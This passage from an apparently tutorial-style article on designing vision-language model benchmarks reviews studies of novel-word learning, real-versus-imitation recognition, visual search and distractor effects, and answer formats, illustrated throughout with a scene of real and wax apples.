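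The basic question is "Where is the dax?", and the model answers by marking a region of the picture. Thai and colleagues count only cases in which the model has correctly located the familiar objects, since a model that doesn't recognise the duck can't rule it out. If *n* is the share of those cases in which it gives the new name to the invented object, and *k* the share in which it gives the name to a familiar one, the score is:

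ME = (*n* − *k*) / (*n* + *k*)

For example, if a model marks the invented object in 50 cases out of 100, a familiar one in 30, and the background or nothing in 20, its score is (50 − 30) / (50 + 30) = 0.25. The last row of the table shows the score of a model that picks one of the objects at random, and is not from the paper.

| Model | One familiar, one invented object | Two familiar, one invented object | Drop |
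|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 0.472 | 0.050 | 0.422 |
| F-LMM | 0.263 | −0.286 | 0.549 |
| LISA | 0.025 | −0.421 | 0.446 |
| Sa2VA | −0.035 | −0.477 | 0.442 |
| Gemini 2.0 | −0.063 | −0.419 | 0.356 |
| OMG-LLaVA | −0.112 | −0.682 | 0.570 |
| Random choice | 0 | −0.333 | 0.333 |

Thai and colleagues conclude that the models show only weak mutual exclusivity and that their performance collapses when a second familiar object is added. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is overstated. The average drop is 0.464, and random choice alone would produce a drop of 0.333 because the second familiar object adds another wrong answer. Four of the six models do score below chance in the harder setting, so they seem to favour familiar objects when given an unfamiliar word.

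The score also leaves out refusals. Gemini marked nothing in nearly 90% of cases, so its score of −0.063 comes from roughly a tenth of them. CogVLM always marked something, because its training included many tasks in which the object was always present. The ranking therefore compares the models only on cases where they marked something.

Another setting has one familiar and two invented objects, so mutual exclusivity can't settle which invented object is the dax. The models also receive a description of the layout, such as that the dax is behind the blicket, which is left of a guitar. When they chose between the invented objects without a description, they picked the wrong one 39–53% of the time, depending on the model. With a description, this fell to 26–38%. Thai and colleagues rank the models by relative improvement, which puts Gemini first and CogVLM last. But the absolute gains they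 report imply that CogVLM still found the dax most often, rising from about 37% correct to 49%, while Gemini rose from about 2% to 29%.

These models are about two years old, and newer ones handle unfamiliar things much better. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), models see one example of an invented concept and a few counterexamples, and must then recognise the concept. GPT-6.1 Terra reached a balanced accuracy of 0.886, where guessing gives 0.5. It did best when the concept was a shape (0.938) and worst when it was a surface pattern (0.812). CLIP and two other vision encoders, using only visual similarity, scored about 0.61.

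The made-up words need care too. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and Shahgir and colleagues suspect that the length of a name in tokens affects how easily a model learns it. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), which tests whether models keep using a made-up name as the object gradually changes, uses only words of exactly three tokens. MEBench pairs words and objects anew for each run, so that no word becomes tied to a particular shape. However, words like "dax" have appeared in studies of children for decades, and a model trained on those studies may have learned that the dax is always the odd-looking object. Inventing new words is therefore safer.

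### Toys

Researchers have long used toys because they are easy to photograph from every side. NORB, a 2004 collection, contains photographs of 50 toy animals, people, aeroplanes, trucks and cars, taken from many angles and under several kinds of lighting. Photographing real aeroplanes this way would have been impractical. HOPE, a later set for testing how well programs work out an object's position and orientation, uses 28 toy groceries that other laboratories can buy. Toys have less of an advantage in rendered scenes, where a real truck is as easy to rotate as a toy one, but collections like Toys4K still supply many ready-made models.

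The main problem with toys is deciding what to call them. In MEBench, the right answer to "Where is the cat?" is a toy-like cat. In RoLA, a set of real objects and look-alikes described below, a toy cat is a look-alike, and labelling it a real cat is an error. A model that applies one fixed rule to toy cats can't satisfy both benchmarks. It has to infer from the question which meaning of "cat" applies.

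People use context to decide whether a toy counts, without noticing that they do. If someone asks how many cars are on the kitchen table, toy cars count, because nobody expects a full-sized one there. If the question is how many cars are outside the house, a toy car on the path does not count. A scene made up entirely of toys is therefore usually safe, because "car" can only mean one thing. The question becomes ambiguous when the toy and the real thing could both be present. A renderer makes this more likely, because it can draw a toy car and a real one at the same size against a plain background, with nothing to show their scale.

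Toys also lack some of the visual information that real objects have. A toy elephant may be the same size as a toy mouse, and its skin may be smooth pink plastic. A model that relies on texture may therefore fail to recognise it, while one that relies on outline may be unaffected. A benchmark that uses only toys cannot show how well either model would recognise real elephants.

### Can models tell an imitation from the real thing?

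Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, collected RoLA, a set of about 500 pictures of real objects and 700 of look-alikes in 16 categories, including cats, alligators, cars and houses. The look-alikes are toys, sculptures, drawings and chance resemblances, such as a random pattern that happens to look like an animal. They tested CLIP, a model that can compare a picture with any piece of text. For pictures of alligators and their look-alikes, for example, they checked whether each picture was closer to "A photo of a real alligator" or to "An image of an object that looks like a alligator". The best pair of phrases gave 81% accuracy, compared with about 58% for always answering "look-alike", since the set has more look-alikes than real objects.

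CLIP turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. For each category, Cohen and colleagues subtracted the average point for the real objects from the average point for the look-alikes, which gave a direction from real to look-alike. They averaged the directions of 15 categories and used that average to classify pictures in the sixteenth as real or look-alike. Accuracy was 87.8% without any text, using the best of several thresholds, and about 95% in combination with a text phrase. Using the direction in image search also raised the share of suitable pictures among the top five from 66% to 83% when the search phrase was "a photo of a real" followed by the category.

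A direction that works for a category it was not calculated from must capture something general, but it's less clear that this is the difference between real things and imitations. Many of the look-alikes are drawings or statues, which also differ from photographs of live animals in style and setting. The team varied colours, materials and lighting to limit such cues, but a difference as broad as that between artwork and nature photographs might still account for much of the result. A wax apple and a real one on the same table share their setting, lighting and style, so RoLA gives little indication of how CLIP would handle them. A better test would calculate the direction from pairs of photographs that differ only in the object.

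Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025), in *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, came closer to this by putting physical objects under a robot's camera: ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects. Eight VLMs wrote a short description of each, and the team compared these with reference descriptions such as "metal tweezers" and "plastic green hammer". All eight models scored lower on the printed objects under CIDEr, a metric that measures overlap in words and phrases and gives extra weight to distinctive ones. Qwen 2.5 VL, the best model on real tools, averaged 1.43 on those and 0.60 on the printed objects. Mistral 3.1, for example, described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling.

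The team attributes the drop to the change in material, but the two sets do not contain the same tools. Only the adjustable wrench, the hammer and the screwdriver appear in both. Six of the ten printed objects are nuts and bolts, which the real set lacks, and a nut on its own may be harder to name than a pair of pliers. Scores also vary a lot from one object to the next, and each set has only ten objects. The models had trouble with these printed objects, but to show that plastic was the reason, the team would need to print copies of the ten real tools.

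The choice of metric mattered as much as the choice of model. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a description fits its picture, barely changed between the two sets. This may be because it doesn't use the reference descriptions, so if CLIP recognises a bolt as poorly as the captioning model does, a wrong description can still get a normal score. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the references, rose for four of the eight models. One likely reason is that every reference for a printed object begins with "plastic" and a colour. A model that calls a "plastic green nut" a "plastic green clip" gets two of the three words right but names the wrong object.

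GPTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how likely a description is given the reference, had a different weakness in that it could give a good score to a description that misidentified the object. LLaVA 1.6 described a black plastic bolt as a firearm with a visible barrel and grip. The description scored −3.86, better than the model's average of −5.52 for the printed objects (scores closer to zero are better). An imitation benchmark that scores free descriptions should at least check the object's identity and its material separately.

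Sometimes an image doesn't contain the information needed to tell an imitation from the real object. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PointVLA*, tested robots that pack bottles of laundry detergent from a conveyor belt. The researchers replaced the bottle with a screen showing a photo of it. The screen was obvious from the side, but to the overhead camera it looked almost exactly like a bottle. OpenVLA and DexVLA, two control models that used only ordinary camera images, tried to pick it up, and DexVLA kept trying. PointVLA, which adds depth measurements to the same camera images, detected that the space above the screen was empty.

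This was a sensible test for a robot, which can carry a depth sensor. It would be a poor test for a VLM that receives only the overhead picture, because a person looking at the same picture might also see a bottle. Li and colleagues note that humans easily recognise the trick, but people standing beside the belt can judge depth by using both eyes and moving their heads. Perfect wax apples pose the same problem, because a person might also mistake them for real apples in a picture.

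### Questions that take the look-alike for granted

The wording of a question can also push a model towards accepting a look-alike. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 258 photographs. For each one, an AI model picked a clearly visible object and a similar one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The models being tested then answered four kinds of question. The table gives the average accuracy over 15 sets of results: ten models answering directly, and five of them again with extended reasoning.

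| Question about a photo with a newspaper | Right response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.36% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.78% |
| Where is the television? | There isn't one | 72.76% |
| Where is the magazine? | There isn't one | 43.51% |

The location questions offer a choice, such as whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half of the picture. This wording and the presence of a similar object each lower the models' scores, and scores fall most when the two are combined. The last two rows use the same form of question, so the 29-point drop between them comes from having something in the picture that could pass for the missing object.

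Letting models reason before answering made this worse. Across the five models tested both ways, accuracy on the last kind of question fell from 60.93% to 40.16%. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus's reasoning correctly stated that a photo contained no licence plate and continued "But I have to answer the question", and the model then chose the sign that the user might have meant. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on these questions involved objects that they had correctly classified as absent when asked directly.

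Many of these errors are therefore not failures of vision, and some may even be reasonable. If a friend points at a folded newspaper in a picture and asks whether "the magazine" is in the upper or lower half, most people would answer and perhaps mention that it's a newspaper. The scoring counts going along with the question as an error, which makes sense for studying false premises but would be a bad way to test whether a model can tell newspapers from magazines.

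In the apple benchmark, the equivalent would be a table with wax apples but no real ones, and the question "Is the real apple to the left or the right of the pear?" A builder can include such items to test whether models go along with a false assumption, but should keep their scores separate from those for neutral questions like "How many real apples are there?", where 0 is an ordinary answer.

### What "real" means in the apple scene

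The word "real" is a problem in the apple scene because it needs a definite meaning and the viewer has to be able to see which apples are real.

Each cue tests something slightly different. A "wax" sticker makes the item partly a reading test. A plastic sheen tests whether the model can judge materials, but shops often sell real apples with a shiny coating, so a glossy apple could be either. A seam is better because fruit doesn't have one, although the model has to notice a thin line and know that it means the apple is fake. The absence of a seam only shows that an apple is real if every wax apple has its seam facing the camera. The program from the previous section guarantees this, but a viewer won't know that without being told in the question.

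The other problem is that all ten objects on the table are computer graphics, so a model asked how many apples are real can defensibly answer "0, this is a rendered image." People would not normally read the question that literally, but this reading is more likely when the scene includes fakes to look for. The builder can rule it out by describing the scene in the question: "Some of the apples on this table are fruit and the others are wax models, which have a visible seam. How many are fruit?"

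This wording also reveals what to look for, which makes the item easier. It tests whether the model can find the seams, while the shorter question about "real apples" also tests whether the model looks for them without being prompted. Both are worth asking, because a model that answers 5 to the short question and 3 to the long one can detect the seams but didn't use them as evidence when answering the short one.

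The right answer also depends on which category the question names. These are the answers for the usual scene of three real apples, two wax apples, four balls and a pear.

| Question | What counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many apples are there? | Real apples, and possibly wax ones | 3 or 5 |
| How many apples are there, including imitations? | Real and wax apples | 5 |
| How many real apples are there? | Real apples | 3 |
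| How many things on the table could you eat? | Real apples and the pear | 4 |

The first question is too ambiguous for the benchmark. The other three work well as a set because they use the same picture but have different answers. A model that answers 5, 5 and 6 probably counted the wax apples as fruit throughout. One that answers 5, 3 and 6 seems to have distinguished the wax apples from real ones when the question mentioned real apples, but still counted them as food.

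## Choosing distractors and setting the difficulty

A real apple is easy to find among bananas but hard to find among wax apples. A benchmark builder can therefore make an item much easier or harder by changing the distractors and keeping the target, question and scoring rule the same. Psychologists have studied for decades how surrounding objects affect people's search for a target, and several groups have recently repeated their experiments with VLMs.

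### What visual search experiments measure

In a visual search experiment, people look for a target in a picture and report whether it is there. The experimenter varies the set size, the number of objects in the picture. Looking for a red T among black Ts is a feature search, because one feature, colour, sets the target apart. People find the red T about equally fast whether there are five letters or fifty, and psychologists say it "pops out". Looking for a red T among red Ls and black Ts is a conjunction search. The Ls share the target's colour and the black Ts share its shape, so only the combination of colour and shape identifies the target, and every extra letter slows people down.

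Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used a public collection of about 76,000 human trials to measure how much each extra object slows people down. In conjunction search, it added 9.2 milliseconds to their response times when the target was present and 25.7 milliseconds when it was absent. People take longer to confirm that a target is absent because they have to check more of the picture.

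Psychologists use the term "slope" for the rate at which accuracy changes as objects are added, and it is more informative than a single score. Suppose one model is right 75% of the time regardless of the number of objects, while another falls steadily from 95% with four objects to 55% with 32. Their averages are about the same, but adding objects lowers only the second model's accuracy. The first model's errors may come from misinterpretation of the question.

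Search also gets harder as the distractors become more like the target and, usually, as they become less like one another. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) tested similarity with pictures of up to 50 circles, one of which was larger than the rest. The model had to name the quarter of the picture that contained the larger circle. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 83% of the time when that circle had a radius of 30 pixels, regardless of how many others there were. At 25 pixels it was right 72% of the time. At 22.5 pixels it was right 43% of the time, and its accuracy fell more clearly as the number of circles grew. So a unique feature pops out only if the difference is big enough. Only wax apples have a seam, but if the seam is thin, the search may still be slow and unreliable.

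### The Delft experiment

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology varied both the number and the mix of distractors, and gave the same pictures to people and models. The task was to say whether each picture contained a solid yellow square, or a cube in the 3D version. They used nine combinations of other objects and seven set sizes, from 4 to 256. Half of the pictures contained the target. With flat and 3D versions and 25 random layouts of each, this made 9 × 7 × 2 × 2 × 25 = 6,300 pictures. Each of the 1,250 participants saw 126 pictures. The three models were lightweight Google models, which answered without reasoning first.

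| Other objects (flat version) | What sets the target apart | Average model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Blue squares, blue circles, or both | Colour | Under 5% at every set size |
| Yellow circles, alone or with blue circles | Shape | Few, but more in large 3D scenes |
| Textured yellow squares | Material | About 50% at 256 objects when the target was present, almost none when it was absent |
| Yellow circles and blue squares | Colour and shape | At most 9% when the target was present, over 50% at 256 objects when it was absent |
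| Yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles | Colour and shape | 40–50% at large set sizes |
| Yellow circles, blue squares and textured yellow squares | Colour, shape and material | 40–50% at large set sizes |

A model that gave the same answer to every picture would be wrong 50% of the time, so in the last two rows the models were barely detecting the target. The two averages are similar, but the models made opposite errors. When the scenes included blue circles, the models tended to answer "present" whether or not the target was there, so those scenes would have looked easy if every picture had contained the target. In the 3D scenes with textured cubes, they nearly always answered "absent" and missed up to 79% of the targets.

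The results for material matter most for the apple benchmark, because a wax apple differs from a real one mainly in material. Material was the hardest single feature for both people and models. In pilot tests, the models also confused solid and textured targets, so Zhang and colleagues added "without any texture on its face" to the question.

Across the 18 combinations of condition and version, human and model error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82, so a builder can use human results as a rough guide to which distractors will be hard for such models. The correlation is weaker evidence that models search as people do, because it only compares the order of the conditions. The conditions range from trivial to very hard, so two different systems could easily agree on most of the order.

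People did better when the scene included blue circles as well as yellow circles and blue squares, but the models did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people ignored everything blue and checked only the yellow objects. In a scene of 128 objects with the target present, that leaves 65 objects to check without the blue circles and 43 with them. Perhaps the models did worse because they answer in a single pass and can't narrow the search first. But they mostly answered "present" in the scenes with blue circles, so it is hard to tell how much they were searching.

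The number of distractors that share the target's colour can matter as much as the total number of distractors. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) describes scenes of 50 objects in which this number varies at random around an average of 25. The variation prevents a model from relying on a fixed ratio, but it also makes some pictures harder than others. A builder who copies the method should record the number for each picture and check whether it affects the results.

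### Difficulty that newer models have outgrown

Newer models find plain conjunction search much easier. Wick tested several on the red T among red Ls and black Ts, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters and 25 pictures for each combination of set size and target presence. The proportions correct at 32 letters were:

| Model | Proportion correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 |
| o4-mini | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended reasoning | 0.90 |
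| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 |

The models hardly ever reported a T that wasn't there, so GPT-4o's score of 0.50 means it answered "no" to nearly every picture. The two frontier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, got 49 out of 50 right. When counting one to four black Ts among black Ls, they got 96.7% and 99.3% of counts exactly right. This kind of difficulty no longer separates the best models, and an apple scene with ten objects probably won't either unless the imitations are hard to recognise.

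When accuracy is this high, its slope is nearly flat and is a poor measure of effort. Wick therefore counted reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working out its answer. GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each extra letter when the target was present and three more when it was absent, the opposite of the human pattern. Opus 4.8 typically used only about five tokens in total, too few to reveal much about effort. Token counts can supplement accuracy, but only for models that reason at some length.

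Changing the distractors separated the two frontier models again, without any increase in set size. In one task, the models had to say whether a picture of short vertical bars also contained a tilted one. When it didn't, GPT-5.5 was right on all 100 pictures and Opus 4.8 on only 51. People easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones but take longer to find a vertical bar among tilted ones. Wick cautions that the wording of the question ("tilted" or "vertical") changed along with the picture and may have contributed to the results.

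The apple scene has a similar asymmetry. A wax apple among real ones has a seam that the others lack, whereas a real apple among wax ones is the only one without a seam. People would probably find the wax apple faster, but the bars suggest that a builder can't assume the same of a model, so it would be safer to test both arrangements.

### Separating number from size and crowding

Adding objects to a picture changes more than their number. If *N* objects each cover an area *a*, they cover a total area of

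*T* = *N* × *a*

Adding objects of the same size to a scene increases the total area they cover and makes the picture more crowded. Keeping the total area constant means shrinking each object, which can remove detail. A drop in accuracy at large set sizes could therefore come from the number of objects, the crowding or the loss of detail.

Zhang and colleagues kept the objects in their flat pictures the same size, with squares 49 pixels wide. Four objects cover about 0.5% of the picture and 256 cover about 30%, so the scenes with the most objects were also by far the most crowded.

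A model might use more tokens on a crowded display just because the letters are hard to read. To test this, Wick included a control that blurred the same layouts of 16 and 32 letters by shrinking each picture and enlarging it again. This smeared the strokes that distinguish a T from an L but left the colours, positions and picture size unchanged. Both frontier models still found the target at every level of blur. GPT-5.5 used more tokens when the blur was extreme, but it used at least as many on the sharp originals as on mildly blurred ones, so difficulty reading small letters was probably not the main reason for its token use. This token result comes only from GPT-5.5, because Opus 4.8 used too few tokens to show a pattern.

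The control didn't include GPT-4o, so it can't show why that model failed at 32 letters. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from a similar search task with 20 to 50 shapes. They drew three horizontal lines across each picture and told the model to scan it strip by strip. GPT-4o's average score in flat scenes rose from 0.48 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score requires success both with and without the target. The lines didn't make the shapes any larger or sharper, so poor resolution can't fully explain GPT-4o's errors on that task.

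Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NumerosityVLM*, separated these factors more systematically in pictures of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures. They made three series:

| Series | Size of each object | Total area | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fixed | Grows with number | Random |
| Fixed total area | Shrinks with number | Fixed | Random |
| Fixed region | Fixed | Grows with number | Within an outline of roughly fixed length |

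Seven models with downloadable weights fell into two groups. The four better ones averaged 77.8% in the baseline series, 79.1% with fixed total area and 77.7% in the fixed region. The three weaker ones averaged 20.2%, 32.2% and 20.9%. Packing the objects into a fixed region thus made almost no difference. Scores may have been higher with fixed total area simply because the objects were easier to see. In that series, a single object covers 500 × 500 pixels and each of 100 objects covers 50 × 50, the baseline size, so the objects are larger than in the baseline whenever there are fewer than 100.

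No single series can isolate the number of objects, but a decline that appears in all of them is hard to attribute to size or crowding. Another approach is to test every combination of size and number. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) does this with pairs of pictures in which an object disappears. Models almost always noticed the change with four or fewer objects, but noticed it less than 60% of the time with more than 32, although larger objects remained easier to track.

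### Three ways a distractor can cause an error

Set size counts all distractors equally, but they can interfere with an answer in different ways. The following examples use the question "How many real apples are there?", where the right answer is 3.

| Addition to the table | How it interferes | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two wax apples | Resemble the target | 5 |
| A patterned cloth and a bright vase | Compete for attention | No particular number |
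| A card reading "12 apples for €4" | Misleads reasoning | 12 |

The card shows 12 so that each error, including this one, produces a different wrong answer. If the card read "5 apples for €2", a reply of 5 could come from either the card or the wax apples.

### Distractors that resemble the target

Resemblance is hard to measure because a model may represent two objects similarly even if they look different to a person. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, measured it inside three models. They used pictures of a single object, such as a red square, and averaged the vectors, or lists of numbers, with which the model represented it. They then subtracted what all the objects had in common, which left one vector for each combination of colour and shape. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the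 same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The models then searched for one combination in pictures of 2 to 40 shapes. For each picture, Savietto and colleagues took the similarity between the target *t* and the most similar distractor *d*:

*s* = max cos(*v*ₜ, *v*_d), over all distractors *d*

They grouped the pictures by *s* and calculated the accuracy in each group. Across models, the correlation between similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. More similar distractors made the models miss more targets and report more that weren't there.

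These correlations are for groups of pictures, so they look stronger than they would for individual pictures. Some of the effect may also come from set size, since a picture with more shapes is more likely to include one that resembles the target. If the builder draws distractors at random from six colours and six shapes, excluding the target's own combination, each distractor has a 10/35 (29%) chance of sharing the target's colour or shape. With ten distractors, the chance that at least one does is about 97%. To measure the effect of similarity, a builder should therefore compare scenes with the same number of objects.

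Most builders can reasonably count shared features instead of measuring vectors. In all three models, objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than objects that shared neither.

Another test is to remove the similar objects. *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes using an image model to erase visually similar distractors and leave the rest of the scene intact. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 22.3 percentage points, depending on the method tested. However, part of the gain could be due to the scene having fewer objects. In the apple scene, it would be better to replace each wax apple with a pear, so that the number of objects stays the same.

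In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) gave models two pictures and asked which objects appeared in both. For 10 of 13 models, accuracy was lower when the shared objects were more alike, though the correlations were small. These shared objects are the targets, so this result is not direct evidence about distractors. The similarity score also came from a text embedding model, which suggests that it compared the objects' names rather than their appearance.

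The measure has the same problem with the number of objects. It uses the most similar pair of shared objects, and a longer list is more likely to contain a similar pair. The scoring also required the list to be exactly right, which is harder for longer lists. The best model scored 35% on scenes with 3 to 7 objects, and no model exceeded about 1% on scenes with 8 to 16. Because a nearly complete list scored zero, the drop in performance may look more sudden than it was.

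Auto-Comp's "Confusion Benchmark" tests whether a model can pick the correct caption from a set of similar ones. Sbrolli and colleagues use "distractors" to mean the wrong answer options. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the simpler "Swap Benchmark" offers the correct caption and one with the colours exchanged. The Confusion Benchmark offers every combination of the same words, including repetitive ones such as "a red cube and a red sphere". On plain pictures of two objects, InternVL3-14B scored 90.3% on the Swap Benchmark and 74.8% on the Confusion Benchmark. With three objects, it scored 82.5% and 39.8%.

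Sbrolli and colleagues conclude that repetition confuses the models, but the number of captions also rises, from 2 to 16 for two objects and from 6 to 729 for three. This gives a model many more chances to choose the wrong one. People's scores barely changed, but people never chose from more than 50 captions. A fairer test with three objects would compare five swapped captions with five repetitive ones.

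*4MT-VLM* (2026) avoids this problem in a test with computer-generated mountain landscapes by keeping the scenes and redrawing only the wrong options. The median distance between the target and the nearest wrong option was 6.8, 31.4 or 42.8 metres, depending on the version. The paper tests the number of peaks separately, using new scenes with one, two and six peaks and the same rendering settings. It also includes a new four-peak set built the same way, so that differences in construction don't affect the comparison.

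### Distractors that compete for attention or mislead reasoning

A busy background can make a question harder or easier for a model, even if nothing in it resembles the target. Auto-Comp pairs plain pictures with realistic ones. A large version of SigLIP 2, one of the strongest image-text matching models tested, scored 52.3% on the Confusion Benchmark for the colours of two objects with plain pictures and 41.8% with realistic ones. Its score on swapped positions rose from 61.4% to 75.2% with realistic pictures, perhaps because floors and furniture help to show where things are. The realistic pictures also had more elaborate captions, so the background may not explain all of either change.

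Other distractors affect what a model does with information it has already seen. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, built Distract-Bench to test this. They started with 800 questions from existing benchmarks, many of them about mathematics, and added something to each picture. The addition had to have an obvious meaning, be true and plausible, and be irrelevant to the question, so that the right answer stayed the same. It could suggest a wrong answer but didn't have to. People designed 100 examples, AI models produced more in the same style, and people checked every picture, which left 506 items.

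GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 3.6. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points, while five versions of it with extra training in reasoning lost 8.1 to 12.8. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points without extended reasoning and 4.0 with it. On the same 506 questions, blur, noise and similar damage to the pictures affected the reasoning models about as much as the models they were based on. The reasoning models' extra weakness therefore seems specific to meaningful additions.

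Sun and colleagues argue that the models treat the added content as evidence. GPT-5 mentioned it in 9.1% of its correct answers and 53.4% of its wrong ones. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since a model that can't find the answer may mention everything in the picture. The evidence would be stronger if the wrong answers matched what the added content suggested, such as a reply of 12 in the apple scene. The builder should also test a blank card in the same place. If accuracy drops equally with both cards, the text isn't the cause.

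Misleading material can still fool much newer models. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models four views of a room. Three showed the same scene, and the fourth showed it after an edit, such as the removal of a basketball. The model had to find the view that contradicted the others. This is difficult because the ball may also be out of sight in an unchanged view, hidden behind furniture or outside the frame. People got 83.3% right and GPT-6 Astra Pro got 39.7%, but Astra got only 7.2% when the edit was a rotated object. The other five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the misleading views were leading them to wrong answers.

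In an earlier set of 100 questions, Cao and colleagues replaced the misleading view with a clear frontal view of the unchanged scene and kept the edited view the same. Astra then scored 100% on removed and exchanged objects, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. It could evidently detect many of the edits once it had a good view for comparison. But the replacement both removed a misleading view and added a helpful one. The team would need a third version, with a view that was neither misleading nor helpful, to find out which change mattered more.

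### A factorial design for the apple scene

A factorial design includes every combination of the factors it varies. For the apple scene, a simple yes/no question will do: "Is there a real apple on this table?" The design has three factors:

- **Imitation type:** wax apples with a visible seam, or apples knitted from red wool
- **Set size:** 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects
- **Target:** one real apple, or none

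This gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells. With 25 images in each, the benchmark has 400 images.

In every image, half of the objects are apple-shaped and half are red balls. A real apple, when present, replaces an imitation. If it replaced a ball, the number of apple-shaped objects would be odd whenever the answer was "yes" and even whenever it was "no". The wax and wool versions use the same layouts, so they differ only in material.

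The camera and table also stay the same at every set size. The 45 cm table from the earlier example can't hold 32 objects at least 10 cm apart, so the builder uses a 90 cm table even for four objects. Each apple is then about 120 pixels wide instead of 240. The seam would shrink as well, so the builder doubles its real width to keep it at 8 pixels.

The scenes with 32 objects are still more crowded than those with four. To check whether this matters, the builder can make another 100 images with four objects packed into a 32 cm square, about as densely as 32 objects on the full table. If the packed scenes are no harder than the spread-out ones, crowding is less likely to explain a decline.

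These invented results show the percentage of correct answers for two models, with images with and without a real apple combined.

| Model | Imitations | 4 objects | 8 objects | 16 objects | 32 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wool | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A | Wax | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | Wool | 100 | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| B | Wax | 100 | 90 | 70 | 60 |

Both models score 80% overall, so a benchmark that mixed the images and reported one score would rate them as equal. Yet model A has trouble with wax even when there are only four objects, while model B can tell both imitations from real fruit but fails in larger scenes. Model A may also answer "yes" when there is no real apple because it mistakes a wax one for real, while model B may answer "no" when there is one because it overlooks it among many objects.

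Changing one factor at a time is enough to find these differences. The builder could vary the material with four objects, then vary the set size with wool. But a third model might handle wax in small scenes and wool in large ones, and fail only when there are many wax apples. Filling all 16 cells would catch this failure, which the one-at-a-time test would miss because none of its images show wax in a large scene.

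With 25 images per cell, each cell's result is imprecise. If a model gets 20 out of 25 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 61% to 91%. Comparing all 200 wax images with all 200 wool images narrows the margin to about 8 percentage points either way. Trends across set sizes are also more reliable than single points. Izadi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's search score in flat scenes fell from 0.71 with 20 shapes to 0.25 with 40, then rose to 0.46 with 50. Ten more shapes are unlikely to have made the search easier, so the rise is probably at least partly noise.

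The builder should test models on a few images from each cell before rendering the whole set. If the best models get everything right, a fainter seam or a more convincing imitation will probably help more than extra objects, which soon become too small to recognise. People should also try each harder version to confirm that they can still find the real apple.

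## Writing the questions and scoring the answers

The same apple scene can come with a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question, or a request for a number or a description. A model's score can vary a lot depending on the format, the wording of the question, and the wrong options offered.

### Choosing an answer format

| Format | Example | Score from guessing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
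| Yes/no | Is there a real apple on the table? | 50%, if the answers are balanced | Models that favour one answer |
| Multiple choice | How many real apples are there: 2, 3, 5 or 9? | 25% | Options that give the answer away |
| Number | How many real apples are there? | The share of the most common count | Finding the number in a longer reply |
| Free text | Describe the apples on the table. | Close to 0% | Deciding which descriptions are right |

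A number is probably the best answer format for counting questions, since the model has no options to choose from and the wrong answers are informative. But the scoring program has to find the number in the reply. If the correct answer is 3, a program that takes the first number will wrongly reject "Of the 5 apples, 3 are real", and one that takes the last number will wrongly reject "3 are real and 2 are wax". The builder can ask for the final answer alone on the last line, and report replies that lack such a line separately so that they aren't mistaken for counting errors.

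Free-text answers need a rule for matching replies to the expected answer, and the choice of rule can change which model scores higher. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues gave models 31,250 ImageNet photographs and a list of all 1,000 classes. For about a quarter of the photographs, LLaVA-OneVision named something that wasn't on the list. With those replies marked wrong, it scored 43.4% and InternVL3.5 scored 64.1%. The team then let the models name the object freely and used a text encoder to find the class name closest in meaning to each reply. LLaVA-OneVision rose to 62.0% and InternVL3.5 fell to 59.2%.

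Multiple choice avoids most of this trouble but makes the questions easier. In *SpatiaLab* (2026), a set of 1,400 questions about spatial relations, every model's accuracy dropped by about 10–25% when it had to answer without options. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) found higher multiple-choice scores on every video dataset it tested, and strict marking of the free answers could not fully explain the gap. The scores from the language model that marked those answers typically varied by only 0.03 points between runs, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

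### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a yes/no set has 200 pictures, half of which contain a real apple. A model answers "yes" for 50 of the 100 pictures with a real apple and "no" for all 100 without one. It gets 50 + 100 = 150 answers right, or 75%. A model that is right on 75 pictures of each kind also scores 75%.

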